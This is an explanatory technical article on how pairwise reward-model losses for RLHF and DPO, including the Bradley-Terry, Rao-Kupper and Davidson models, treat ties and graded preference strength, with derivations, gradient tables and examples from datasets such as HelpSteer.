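# Ties and preference strength in the loss functions of pairwise reward models

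## What does the standard pairwise loss assume about a judgement?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions the way people want. Human annotators cannot judge every response produced during training, so they compare a limited number, developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model scores the rest. Developers then use the reward as the target of the reinforcement learning or to filter responses. For Meta's chat models, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on it.

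Most reward models begin as language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual conversion, which adds a small linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the end of the response to a single number.

For each training example, an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Learning scores from these choices requires an assumption about how scores give rise to judgements. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model (1952), which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results.

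### From a noisy comparison to a probability

The reward gap Δ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second. Suppose that an annotator perceives this gap as Δ + ε, where ε is a random error, and picks the first response whenever Δ + ε is above zero. The error arises because annotators skim, get tired, and weigh things a little differently from one another.

The first response therefore wins whenever ε is greater than −Δ. Now let ε follow the standard logistic distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. Under it, the chance that ε falls below some value t is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). So:

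P(first response wins) = 1 − σ(−Δ) = σ(Δ)

A reward gap of 0 gives a win probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert derives the same formula by giving each response a positive strength p, letting the first one win with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and writing each strength as e raised to the reward. The version with noise is more useful here because it shows where the assumptions enter. It is also used outside language modelling. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a paper in decision analysis, models a decision-maker's perceived strength of preference as a latent strength plus a standard logistic error.

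One assumption is that each response can be represented by a single score, so the gaps between scores must add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Real annotators' judgements need not fit this pattern.

The loss also assumes that the error has the same spread for every pair. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a reward gap of 1 is a little over half of a typical error. Annotator noise is in effect the unit of reward, and this causes most of the problems with grades.

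The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to the reward of both responses does not change the loss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that their best reward model's scores ran from −33.50 to 2.654 on one benchmark. They warn that such scores are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The model also has only two outcomes. σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) sum to 1, which leaves no probability for "these are equal". When the gap is zero, the model predicts that if many annotators are asked to name a winner, half will name each response, not that they will judge the two equal. A model that gives ties their own probability needs an extra parameter.

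Turn the formula round and it gives the meaning of the gap:

Δ = log( P(first wins) / P(second wins) )

The gap between the two responses' rewards is the log-odds that an annotator would choose the first. If nine annotators in ten would choose it, the gap is log 9, about 2.2, whether those nine thought it far better or chose it only because the other response was missing a comma.

### The loss, its gradient and DPO

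Training adjusts the network weights to maximize the probability of the recorded winners. If Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(Δ). The derivative of this loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each training step pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down with equal strength, 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability that the reward model still gives to the loser winning.

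| Reward gap Δ (winner minus loser) | Probability of the recorded result | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push to widen the gap shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so for a single pair with one recorded winner, a wider gap always lowers the loss slightly. Disagreement between annotators keeps gaps finite. Suppose that a share q of annotators picks the first response. The opposing pushes then balance where σ(Δ) = q, which is the log-odds formula again. The gap settles at 1 if 73% of annotators pick the first response and at 4.6 if 99% do, but it keeps growing if they all do. Datasets rarely hold enough votes on one pair to estimate q, so the network has to learn it from similar pairs. Developers also cut training short. Touvron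 and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each made a single pass over their comparisons because further passes led to overfitting.

Many experiments on ties and grades use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead of training a separate reward model. In RLHF the language model is trained to raise its reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a fixed reference copy of itself. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives the reward of response y to prompt x as β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the gap. Here π is the language model in training and π_ref is the reference copy. DPO puts this implicit reward into −log σ(Δ) and trains the language model directly on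 the pairs. With β = 0.1, the gap is 0.5 when the winner has become about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference and the loser's probability has not changed. Only the definition of the reward changes, so any modified pairwise loss has a DPO version. Wang and colleagues built three this way.

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. RewardBench measures this on 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, from ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning in maths and code. RM-Bench covers similar categories with harder pairs. When *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) called RewardBench nearly saturated because top models exceeded 95%, the best earlier model scored 70.1% on RM-Bench. Reward accuracy depends only on the sign of Δ, so a reward model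 whose gaps were all ten times too wide would have the same accuracy as one whose gaps were correct.

### What a grade can mean

Annotators often do more than name a winner, and the plain loss ignores the rest. The best-known public examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, whose labels run from −3 to +3. A label of −3, −2 or −1 means that Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, and the positive numbers say the same of Response 2. (The sign therefore runs opposite to Δ, if Response 1 is the first response.)

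Wang and colleagues gave annotators six grades plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid, although people describe this as a seven-level scale. They left out the zero to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Some annotators plainly disliked this forced choice, because they picked a winner and then wrote in the comment box that the two responses were equal.

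The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference come from averaging. For each pair, the team averaged the three annotations closest to one another and rounded the result, discarding pairs where those three lay more than two points apart. Three annotations on the same side average at least 1 in size, so they can't round to zero. Annotations on opposite sides can stay within two points only if they are all −1 or +1. A zero built from three annotations therefore means that all three annotators found one response slightly better but split two to one over which. Zeros make up 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the 2025 successor dataset uses the same grades and averaging. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss for graded data and defines level zero as a pair that the annotator finds about equal or is unsure about. That definition is reasonable, but HelpSteer's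 annotators had no such option.

Touvron and colleagues also required annotators to pick a winner. The annotators then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

A grade of preference strength could measure how much better the winner is, how certain the annotator is of having picked the right one, or what share of other annotators would pick the same winner. People can mix these up in everyday language without much harm, but a loss function has to be based on one of them.

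The HelpSteer guidelines mostly define preference strength by the size of the difference between two responses. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other is not, and "better" applies when one response is clearly preferable but the other is still acceptable. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal preference. Because people disagree about personal preferences, this last label also partly reflects how much annotators would agree.

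The three meanings can differ for the same pair, because the size of the difference can be tiny while certainty and agreement are about as high as they can be. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is "Canberra" while the other is "Canberra" followed by a sentence that repeats it. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, annotators who find two responses otherwise tied should prefer the shorter one, so they all pick the first response without hesitation and mark it "slightly better".

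The Bradley-Terry model uses only annotators' votes, and its loss estimates the log-odds of those votes as the reward gap between two responses. Suppose one response contains a superfluous sentence and 99 of 100 annotators choose the shorter one. The correct gap is then 4.6. If one response instead contains a serious error that a fifth of the annotators overlook, the vote is 80 to 20 and the correct gap is 1.4. Even when training works as intended, the superfluous sentence produces a gap more than three times as wide as the serious error.

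A developer can therefore misread the "slightly better" label in two ways. Reading it as an instruction to keep the gap small contradicts the votes on the Canberra pair, and reading it as a warning that the choice may be wrong misrepresents annotators who had no doubt. Strong grades can also occur with a small gap. If half of the annotators find a rhymed poem much better than one in free verse and the other half find it much worse, every grade is strong but the Bradley-Terry gap is zero.

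The conflict arises because the standard loss assumes that every pair has the same amount of noise. If the error on a given pair is s times as wide as the standard one, the win probability is σ(Δ/s). The Canberra pair has a small Δ and a much smaller s, because the difference is trivial but obvious. The standard loss sets s to 1 for every pair, so the model learns the ratio Δ/s instead of Δ, and a small difference that is easy to see can get the same score gap as a large one that is hard to see. If s really were constant, size and agreement would rise together, and a grade could directly measure the gap.

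Grades and votes seem to be correlated, at least in Meta's data. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness picked the annotator's winner in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's test set, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Touvron and colleagues add that human annotators also agree with one another more often on more distinct pairs. So cases like Canberra probably don't make up most of the data, and a grade carries some information about the votes, whatever annotators meant by it and however consistently they use the scale.

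The bottom category is harder to defend because it combines "negligibly better", which describes the size of the gap, with "unsure", which describes the annotator's certainty. An annotator comparing two nearly identical emails would choose it, and so would one comparing two long proofs that reach opposite conclusions, neither of which the annotator can check. For the emails, the label is decent evidence that the gap is close to zero. It is very little evidence about the proofs, since one of them is wrong and an expert would probably have called the other "significantly better". Either kind of pair would produce an accuracy of 54.7%, barely above chance.

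## How do the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give ties a probability?

Ties were a practical problem long before language models, because people in consumer tests often say they have no preference between two samples. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes two formal methods for handling ties, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970. Each adds a single tie parameter, ν, to the Bradley-Terry model, which sets how often evenly matched responses tie.

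### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper kept the assumption that the annotator perceives the reward gap Δ with a random error, as Δ + ε, but changed how this perception determines the verdict. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote their reasoning that judges whose perception is not sharp enough "may not be able to express any real preference" between similar items. The annotator therefore names a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* calls the judge's "threshold of sensory perception".

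The annotator picks the first response if Δ + ε is above α, picks the second if it is below −α, and calls a tie anywhere in between. The first response wins when ε is greater than α − Δ, and because ε follows the standard logistic distribution, the chance of that is 1 − σ(α − Δ). The same step for the second response gives all three probabilities:

P(first wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

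P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − α) − σ(−Δ − α)

The tie parameter is ν = e^α. If each response has a strength p equal to e raised to its reward, the first response wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + νp₂), as though its opponent were ν times as strong as it is. The tie probability equals (ν² − 1) · P(first wins) · P(second wins), which is the form that most code uses. When α = 0, ν = 1, so ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Adding more thresholds would give more than three categories. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) presents an early generalization of this kind, with the tie models as special cases.

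Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) wrote out the Rao-Kupper model for reward models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, with θ in place of ν. Their example of a pair that could easily fall inside the threshold is two responses to a user who wants help with an outdoor running routine. One asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average reward gap between the two was 0.0027 across ten reward models trained on the dataset. A gap near zero shows only that annotators would split evenly, but for these two questions the likely reason is indifference.

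The threshold turns a larger share of votes into ties for the worse response than for the better one. Suppose that Δ is 2 and that an annotator without a tie option picks whichever response seems better. That annotator picks the first response 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. Adding a tie option with ν = 3 turns 19% of the votes for the first response into ties, and 64% of the votes for the second. The annotator prefers the second response only when an error in perception outweighs the gap of 2. Most such errors outweigh it only slightly, so the preference is usually weak and the tie option removes most of these mistaken votes. The odds of the first response winning rather than losing therefore rise from 7.4 to 16.5.

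### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson thought that allowing ties should not change the odds of one item winning rather than the other. He started from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom became so closely associated with the Bradley-Terry model that people sometimes call the model Bradley-Terry-Luce, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*.

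Under the axiom as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) state it in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, the chance of picking an item from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. The odds between two items therefore don't depend on the other items in the set. If annotators prefer response A to response B by three to one, adding a response C will take votes from both, but the annotators who still choose A or B will split three to one.

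Davidson applied the same principle to ties. A tie option may take votes from both responses, but the odds of winning to losing should remain e^Δ, as in the Bradley-Terry model. This fixes the ratio of wins to losses but not the tie probability, which Davidson made proportional to the geometric mean of the other two, √(P(first wins) · P(second wins)). The geometric mean shrinks as the responses become less evenly matched, so ties are most common between equals. If the tie probability were proportional to the ordinary average instead, it would be the same for every pair, however lopsided.

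These two requirements determine the whole model. Write the win probability as k · e^(Δ/2) and the loss probability as k · e^(−Δ/2). Their ratio is e^Δ, as the axiom demands, and their geometric mean is k. Let the tie probability be 2ν · k. The three must sum to 1, so k is 1/Z, where Z = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν, and:

P(first wins) = e^(Δ/2) / Z

P(second wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / Z

P(tie) = 2ν / Z

With ν = 0 the result is again the Bradley-Terry model. The factor of 2 follows Chen and colleagues. Davidson's original formula lacks it, as do the versions in Bradley and in Firth and colleagues (who write δ for ν), so ν = 1 here corresponds to ν = 2 in the statistics literature. Using ν = 1 in the original formula gives equal responses a tie probability of one third instead of one half.

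### The same pair under both models

Chen and colleagues assumed that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The two models then give the same probabilities when the gap is zero and diverge as it grows.

| Reward gap Δ | Rao-Kupper (ν = 3): win, tie, loss | Win-to-loss odds | Davidson (ν = 1): win, tie, loss | Win-to-loss odds |
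|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 4.4 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 16.5 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 156 | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 | 55 |

For wide gaps, the tie probability in Davidson's model falls in proportion to e^(−Δ/2), much more slowly than in Rao and Kupper's, where it falls in proportion to e^(−Δ). At a gap of 4, the probability of a tie in Davidson's model is still about one in five.

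The gap between two rewards has a different meaning in each model. In the Davidson model, as in the Bradley-Terry model, it is the log-odds that an annotator who picks a winner will pick the first response. In the Rao-Kupper model, it is a distance on the annotator's scale of perception, and the log-odds are larger than the gap. For example, a gap of 2 gives log-odds of 2.8.

The two models therefore learn different gaps from the same annotations. Suppose that 53% of annotators prefer the first response, 39% call a tie and 7% prefer the second. Davidson's model with ν = 1 fits these percentages with a gap of 2. The Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 cannot fit them exactly, and its best fit has a gap of about 1.3.

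Much of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards. Fitting Davidson's model to the Rao-Kupper probabilities at a gap of 2 (0.71, 0.25 and 0.04) gives a gap of 3.2 and probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.03, which few datasets could distinguish from the originals. Over the range in the table, Davidson's model comes close to reproducing the Rao-Kupper probabilities when its reward gaps are 1.5 to 1.8 times as large. This fits Bradley's conclusion that the two methods give very similar results in practice and that choosing between them is "a matter of intuitive appeal".

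His verdict came from experiments in which the size of the scale hardly mattered. Scale also hardly matters for reward accuracy, but it does matter in reinforcement learning and in DPO, because with β fixed, a wider reward gap means the language model has moved further from its reference copy. A developer who swaps one tie model for the other without adjusting β therefore also changes how far the language model moves.

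To test which model describes annotators better, one can show the same pairs to two groups and give only one group a tie option. Under the Davidson model, the win-to-loss odds should be the same in both groups. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the odds should be more lopsided in the group with the tie option, because a larger share of mistaken votes than of correct votes become ties. The Rao-Kupper prediction seems more plausible for annotators who skim, because their mistaken votes tend to reflect weakly held preferences.

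### Losses and gradients

Both models become training losses in the usual way, with each pair contributing minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome. If the first response is the winner, the four cases are:

Rao-Kupper, win: −log σ(Δ − α)

Rao-Kupper, tie: −log σ(Δ − α) − log σ(−Δ − α) − log(ν² − 1)

Davidson, win: log Z − Δ/2

Davidson, tie: log Z − log 2ν

The Rao-Kupper loss for a win is the standard logistic loss with a constant subtracted from the gap. The loss for a tie is the sum of the losses for a win by each response, minus a constant. The order of the two responses in the data doesn't affect the tie loss in either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model. Chen and colleagues use the DPO versions of both losses.

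The gradients are simple once the probabilities replace the exponentials. The derivative of −log σ(Δ − α) with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ − α)), which is minus the probability that the first response fails to win. In the Davidson case, the derivative of log Z is (e^(Δ/2) − e^(−Δ/2)) / 2Z, or half the difference between the win and loss probabilities. Carrying this through gives the force that each label exerts on the gap:

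| Recorded outcome | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| First response wins | up by P(loss) + P(tie) | up by P(loss) + ½ P(tie) |
| Tie | down by P(win) − P(loss) | down by ½ (P(win) − P(loss)) |

Training on a tie moves the gap Δ toward zero. When Δ is positive, the win probability exceeds the loss probability and the gap shrinks, and when Δ is negative, the gap moves up. At Δ = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the tie leaves the gap unchanged. In the plain logistic loss, only a label that contradicts the gap's sign can shrink it. With the values of ν above, the loss on a tied pair never falls below log 2, about 0.69, because even evenly matched responses have a 50% chance of producing a winner.

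With the same two settings as before, the forces are:

| Reward gap Δ | Rao-Kupper: push from a win | Rao-Kupper: pull from a tie | Davidson: push from a win | Davidson: pull from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues describe the Rao-Kupper pull as more aggressive than Davidson's, and the difference is large at wide gaps. At a gap of 4, a single tie cancels about 18 wins in the Rao-Kupper loss and about three in Davidson's, because the Rao-Kupper model gives a lower probability to a tie between two clearly different responses. Careless tie labels therefore do more damage under Rao-Kupper. If some annotators press "equal" to get through the queue faster, the Rao-Kupper loss will narrow many gaps that should be wide.

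When several annotators judge the same pair, the loss is smallest at some intermediate gap between the two items' scores. In Davidson's model, this is the gap at which an item's predicted win probability plus half the predicted tie probability equals its observed share of wins plus half the observed share of ties, so a tie counts as half a win for each item. In Bradley's version of the Rao-Kupper equations, a tie counts as a full preference for both items.

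Firth and colleagues point out that Davidson's half-win rule makes the ranking independent of ν in a tournament where every item meets every other item equally often. His model then gives the same ranking as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Preference data aren't balanced in this way, since each prompt has its own responses and usually just one comparison, so developers of reward models have to take ν into account.

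### Davidson's model as two comparisons

At ν = 1, Davidson's model has a second interpretation. The denominator Z is then e^(Δ/2) + 2 + e^(−Δ/2), which is the square of e^(Δ/4) + e^(−Δ/4). Dividing through gives:

P(first wins) = σ(Δ/2)²

P(tie) = 2 · σ(Δ/2) · σ(−Δ/2)

P(second wins) = σ(−Δ/2)²

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each at half the gap, where a response must win both to win overall and a split is a tie. At a gap of 2, the first response wins each comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.73. It wins both with probability 0.53, loses both with probability 0.07, and splits them with probability 0.39, as in the table above.

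The loss splits up in the same way. It is −2 log σ(Δ/2) for a win, and −log σ(Δ/2) − log σ(−Δ/2) for a tie, minus a constant that has no effect on training. A developer can therefore train Davidson's model at ν = 1 with ordinary Bradley-Terry code by halving the gap, entering every win twice and entering every tie once in each direction. For a separate reward model, the halving only changes the units, and the gaps between rewards come out twice as large as they would under the plain loss on the same duplicated data. For DPO, it is equivalent to halving β. At ν = 1, the tie model is thus the standard loss plus a rule for entering ties, so any benefit over the standard loss has to come from that rule or from the change in scale.

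The equivalence does not hold for other values of ν. Two annotators who share tastes or follow the same guidelines will disagree less often than independent ones, so their ν should be below 1. A ν above 1 gives more ties than independent disagreement could produce.

The identity also shows that a tie can mean different things in the two models. In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie occurs when one annotator cannot see enough of a difference between the responses. In the two-comparison version of Davidson's model, it occurs when two judgements contradict each other, even if neither judge found the responses equal. The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference come from split votes, so they are closer to Davidson's ties, while ties recorded with an explicit "equal" button are closer to Rao and Kupper's.

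### Setting the tie parameter

If the tie rate T between evenly matched responses is known, setting Δ = 0 in the formulas gives ν = (1 + T)/(1 − T) for Rao-Kupper and ν = T/(1 − T) for Davidson. A tie rate of 50% gives the values Chen and colleagues used, 3 and 1 respectively, and a rate of 20% gives 1.5 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues assumed their rate and did not tune it. They say the choice worked well and that tuning would probably improve on it.

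Nobody observes T. A dataset shows only the tie rate over all of its pairs, which is lower than T because most pairs are not evenly matched. Suppose that annotators call 20% of pairs ties and that every pair has a gap of 2. Then Davidson's ν must be about 0.39, which implies that equal responses tie 28% of the time. The Rao-Kupper ν must be about 2.5, which implies 43%. Using 20% as T would set ν too low in both models, and by more in the Rao-Kupper model.

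When many annotators judge the same pair, each model's tie parameter can be calculated from their votes without knowing the gap beforehand. *Paired comparisons with ties* gives Davidson's tie probability as a constant times the square root of the product of the win and loss probabilities, so the constant is the tie share divided by that square root, and ν is half the constant. For Rao-Kupper, the log-odds of a win are Δ − α and the log-odds of a loss are −Δ − α, so their average is −α. If 50 out of 100 annotators prefer the first response, 30 call a tie and 20 prefer the second, Davidson's ν is 0.47 with a gap of 0.92, and the Rao-Kupper ν is 2 with a gap of 0.69.

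Preference datasets seldom have 100 votes on a pair. Pooling the pairs and applying the same formulas to the totals does not solve this if the order of the responses is random. The first and second responses then win equally often overall, so the formulas give the ν that would be correct if every gap were zero.

The remaining option is to learn ν along with the rewards. In Davidson's model, the derivative of the loss with respect to log ν is P(tie) for a pair with a winner and P(tie) − 1 for a tied pair. Summed over the dataset, this is the number of ties the model predicts minus the number annotators recorded. Training therefore raises ν when the model predicts too few ties and lowers it when the model predicts too many, and at the optimum the totals match, as Firth and colleagues note. Bradley's survey gives a separate equation for the Rao-Kupper threshold, but it isn't such a simple comparison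 of counts. Both models need data with ties to learn the parameter. On forced-choice data, every example pushes the tie probability down, so ν moves toward the value at which the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Using one value of ν for the whole dataset assumes that readiness to call a tie is the same for all annotators and all kinds of prompt. Firth and colleagues say that different contexts call for different values. How much ignoring this harms a reward model depends on which annotators judge which prompts.

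Suppose two annotators, A and B, have identical taste. On a certain kind of pair, both prefer the first response at odds of e^4 whenever they name a winner, so the correct Davidson gap is 4. However, A calls evenly matched responses equal 20% of the time, and B does so 80% of the time. A developer trains on their labels with ν = 1. If the developer divides the pairs between them at random, the learned gap is about 3.4, which is tolerable. If A judges all the code and B judges all the poetry, the learned gap is about 6.0 for code and 2.0 for poetry, although the difference in quality is the same.

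A separate ν for each annotator or each type of task would fix this, if the dataset records who judged what. Reward accuracy does not reveal the problem, because every gap still has the right sign. The problem shows up in reinforcement learning, where the same penalty β applies to every prompt and the language model can gain three times as much reward from better code as from better poems.

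## What happens if tied pairs are dropped, split evenly or forced into a winner?

Developers can also handle ties without a tie model by keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and changing the data. They can drop the tied pairs, count each tie as half a win for each response, or make annotators name a winner even when they see no difference.

### Dropping ties

Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded each winner as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", with no option for a tie. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward model and its DPO models on pairs with the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. This removes weak preferences, including any ties that annotators had to record as weak preferences. Some close pairs may remain, because annotators sometimes edited the winning response to improve it and Meta ranked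 the edited version above the original. Even a light edit therefore counts as a full win.

The online stage of training for Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba, in effect forces a choice between tied responses, though Chen and colleagues cite Qwen2 as a second example of discarding ties. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those two. Nobody judges a tie, because the responses in the middle never form a pair. On an easy prompt, though, all the responses may be equally good, and then the best and the worst differ mostly by the reward model's error. The description includes no minimum gap, so such a pair would count as a clear win.

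The effect of dropping ties on the reward gap depends on how the ties arise. Under Davidson's model, the Bradley-Terry loss still learns the correct gap from the remaining votes. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the remaining votes favor the higher-reward response too heavily, so the learned gap is too large. With ν = 3, for example, a true gap of 2 becomes 2.8. The error grows with the true gap but never exceeds log ν, which is 1.1 here. Meta's filter resembles a Rao-Kupper threshold at the boundary between "slightly better" and "better", so it probably inflates gaps too.

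Even when the estimated gap stays correct, dropping ties wastes annotations that the developer has paid for, as Chen and colleagues object. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a quantity, can measure this waste. In Davidson's model with a known ν of 1, ties add no information about the gap when its true value is 0. But a developer who drops them needs about 1.5 times as many annotations to estimate a gap of 2 equally well, and nearly four times as many for a gap of 4.

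Ties matter most between unequal responses because wide gaps produce very few losses to count. When the gap grows from 4 to 5, the share of losses among votes with a winner falls only from 1.8% to 0.7%, while the tie rate falls from 21% to 14%, a change that is much easier to detect.

Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair for such estimates, so the effect of dropping ties appears across similar pairs instead. Suppose longer answers usually win because they contain more facts, but annotators call a tie when the extra length is padding. Without the tied pairs, the reward model trains on examples of longer answers winning but on none in which length made no difference.

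There is still a case for dropping close pairs, because their labels are noisy. Llama 2's reward model suggests this, since its accuracy was near chance on pairs with the lowest grade of preference strength.

### Splitting a tie evenly

A soft label of 0.5 gives each response half a win:

Loss for a tie = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

When a tie is split evenly, the half counted as a win pushes the reward gap Δ up by ½(1 − σ(Δ)), and the half counted as a loss pushes it down by ½σ(Δ). The net push is ½ − σ(Δ). At Δ = 2 this is −0.38, compared with −0.67 for Rao-Kupper with ν = 3 and −0.23 for Davidson with ν = 1.

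An evenly split tie competes with wins, which push at different strengths in the three losses, so the even split is not necessarily a middle course. The number of wins that one tie cancels is the pull from the tie divided by the push from a win.

| Reward gap Δ | Even split: pull, wins cancelled | Rao-Kupper (ν = 3): pull, wins cancelled | Davidson (ν = 1): pull, wins cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
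| 1 | 0.23, 0.9 | 0.37, 0.7 | 0.12, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.38, 3.2 | 0.67, 2.3 | 0.23, 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.48, 27 | 0.94, 18 | 0.38, 3.2 |

By this measure the even split restrains wide gaps more than either tie model.

For a separate reward model, splitting ties evenly is equivalent to using Davidson's model at ν = 1, with all rewards half as large. A win counts twice as much as each half of a tie, as it does in the duplicated data that reproduce Davidson's model at ν = 1 with ordinary Bradley-Terry code. A developer who splits ties evenly is therefore already using a tie model, but with a tie parameter that nobody chose. If evenly matched responses tie much more or less than half the time, no single change of units makes an even split equivalent to Davidson's model.

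In DPO, splitting tied pairs evenly holds the model near its starting point rather than making the two responses equally likely. Chen and colleagues show that if the true preference probability is 0.5, the ideal language model keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities that its reference copy had. If the reference copy was 100 times as likely to write the first response as the second, the trained model should be too.

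If a developer copies each tied pair in both directions without halving the weights, each tie counts as two comparisons in the reward model's training. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models, also counts a draw as two comparisons. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site updates its ratings after a draw by applying a win and a loss simultaneously, each at full weight. The total force is then 1 − 2σ(Δ), or −0.76 at a gap of 2.

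### Forcing a winner

Liu and colleagues worked out what happens when annotators have no tie option. They assume that annotators behave as in the Rao-Kupper model, and that those who would have called a tie pick either response with equal probability. The first response then wins with probability P(first wins) + ½P(tie), and the Bradley-Terry loss fits the log-odds of that probability. Substituting the Rao-Kupper formulas and rearranging gives:

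Fitted gap = Δ − log( (c·e^Δ + 1) / (e^Δ + c) ), where c = (1 + ν²)/2ν

When Δ is positive, the logarithm is positive, so the fitted gap is too narrow. The shrinkage approaches log c as Δ grows but never exceeds it. Liu and colleagues write θ for ν, so in their notation the limit is log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)).

With ν = 3 and a true gap of 2, the first response wins outright 71.1% of the time and ties 24.6% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly raises its share of wins to 83.4%, which gives log-odds of 1.61, below the true gap of 2.

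| ν | Tie rate between equals | Fitted gap for a true gap of 1 | For a true gap of 2 | For a true gap of 4 | Maximum shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 | 1.83 | 3.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 1.30 | 3.08 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.36 | 0.88 | 2.47 | 1.62 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the bias, though bounded, can be substantial because reward gaps are typically narrow. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, the gap, averaged across ten reward models, was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of pairs.

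The formula also covers the even split, which gives each response half of every tie. Coin flips give the same result on average but add noise, so with ν = 3 and a true gap of 2, a developer who uses them needs about 1.8 times as many comparisons to match the even split's precision. In the same example, the estimated gap shrinks to 1.61 under the even split and to 1.20 if the developer enters each tie as a full win in both directions, as Chatbot Arena does.

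It is less clear how much harm the shrinkage does. The fitted gap is zero when the true gap is zero and grows with it, so a perfectly fitted reward model still ranks every pair correctly, and only the sizes of the gaps change. At ν = 3, gaps of up to 4 keep 75% to 88% of their size, and lowering β by about a fifth would undo most of the effect on reinforcement learning.

The theorem also has a flaw when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and ν = 3. The theorem gives fitted gaps of 0.77 between neighbours and 1.61 between the best and the worst. But the gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which is 1.54, so no single reward function satisfies the theorem for all three pairs. The proof shows that a reward function with the required win probabilities would be the best fit, but it assumes that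 such a function exists.

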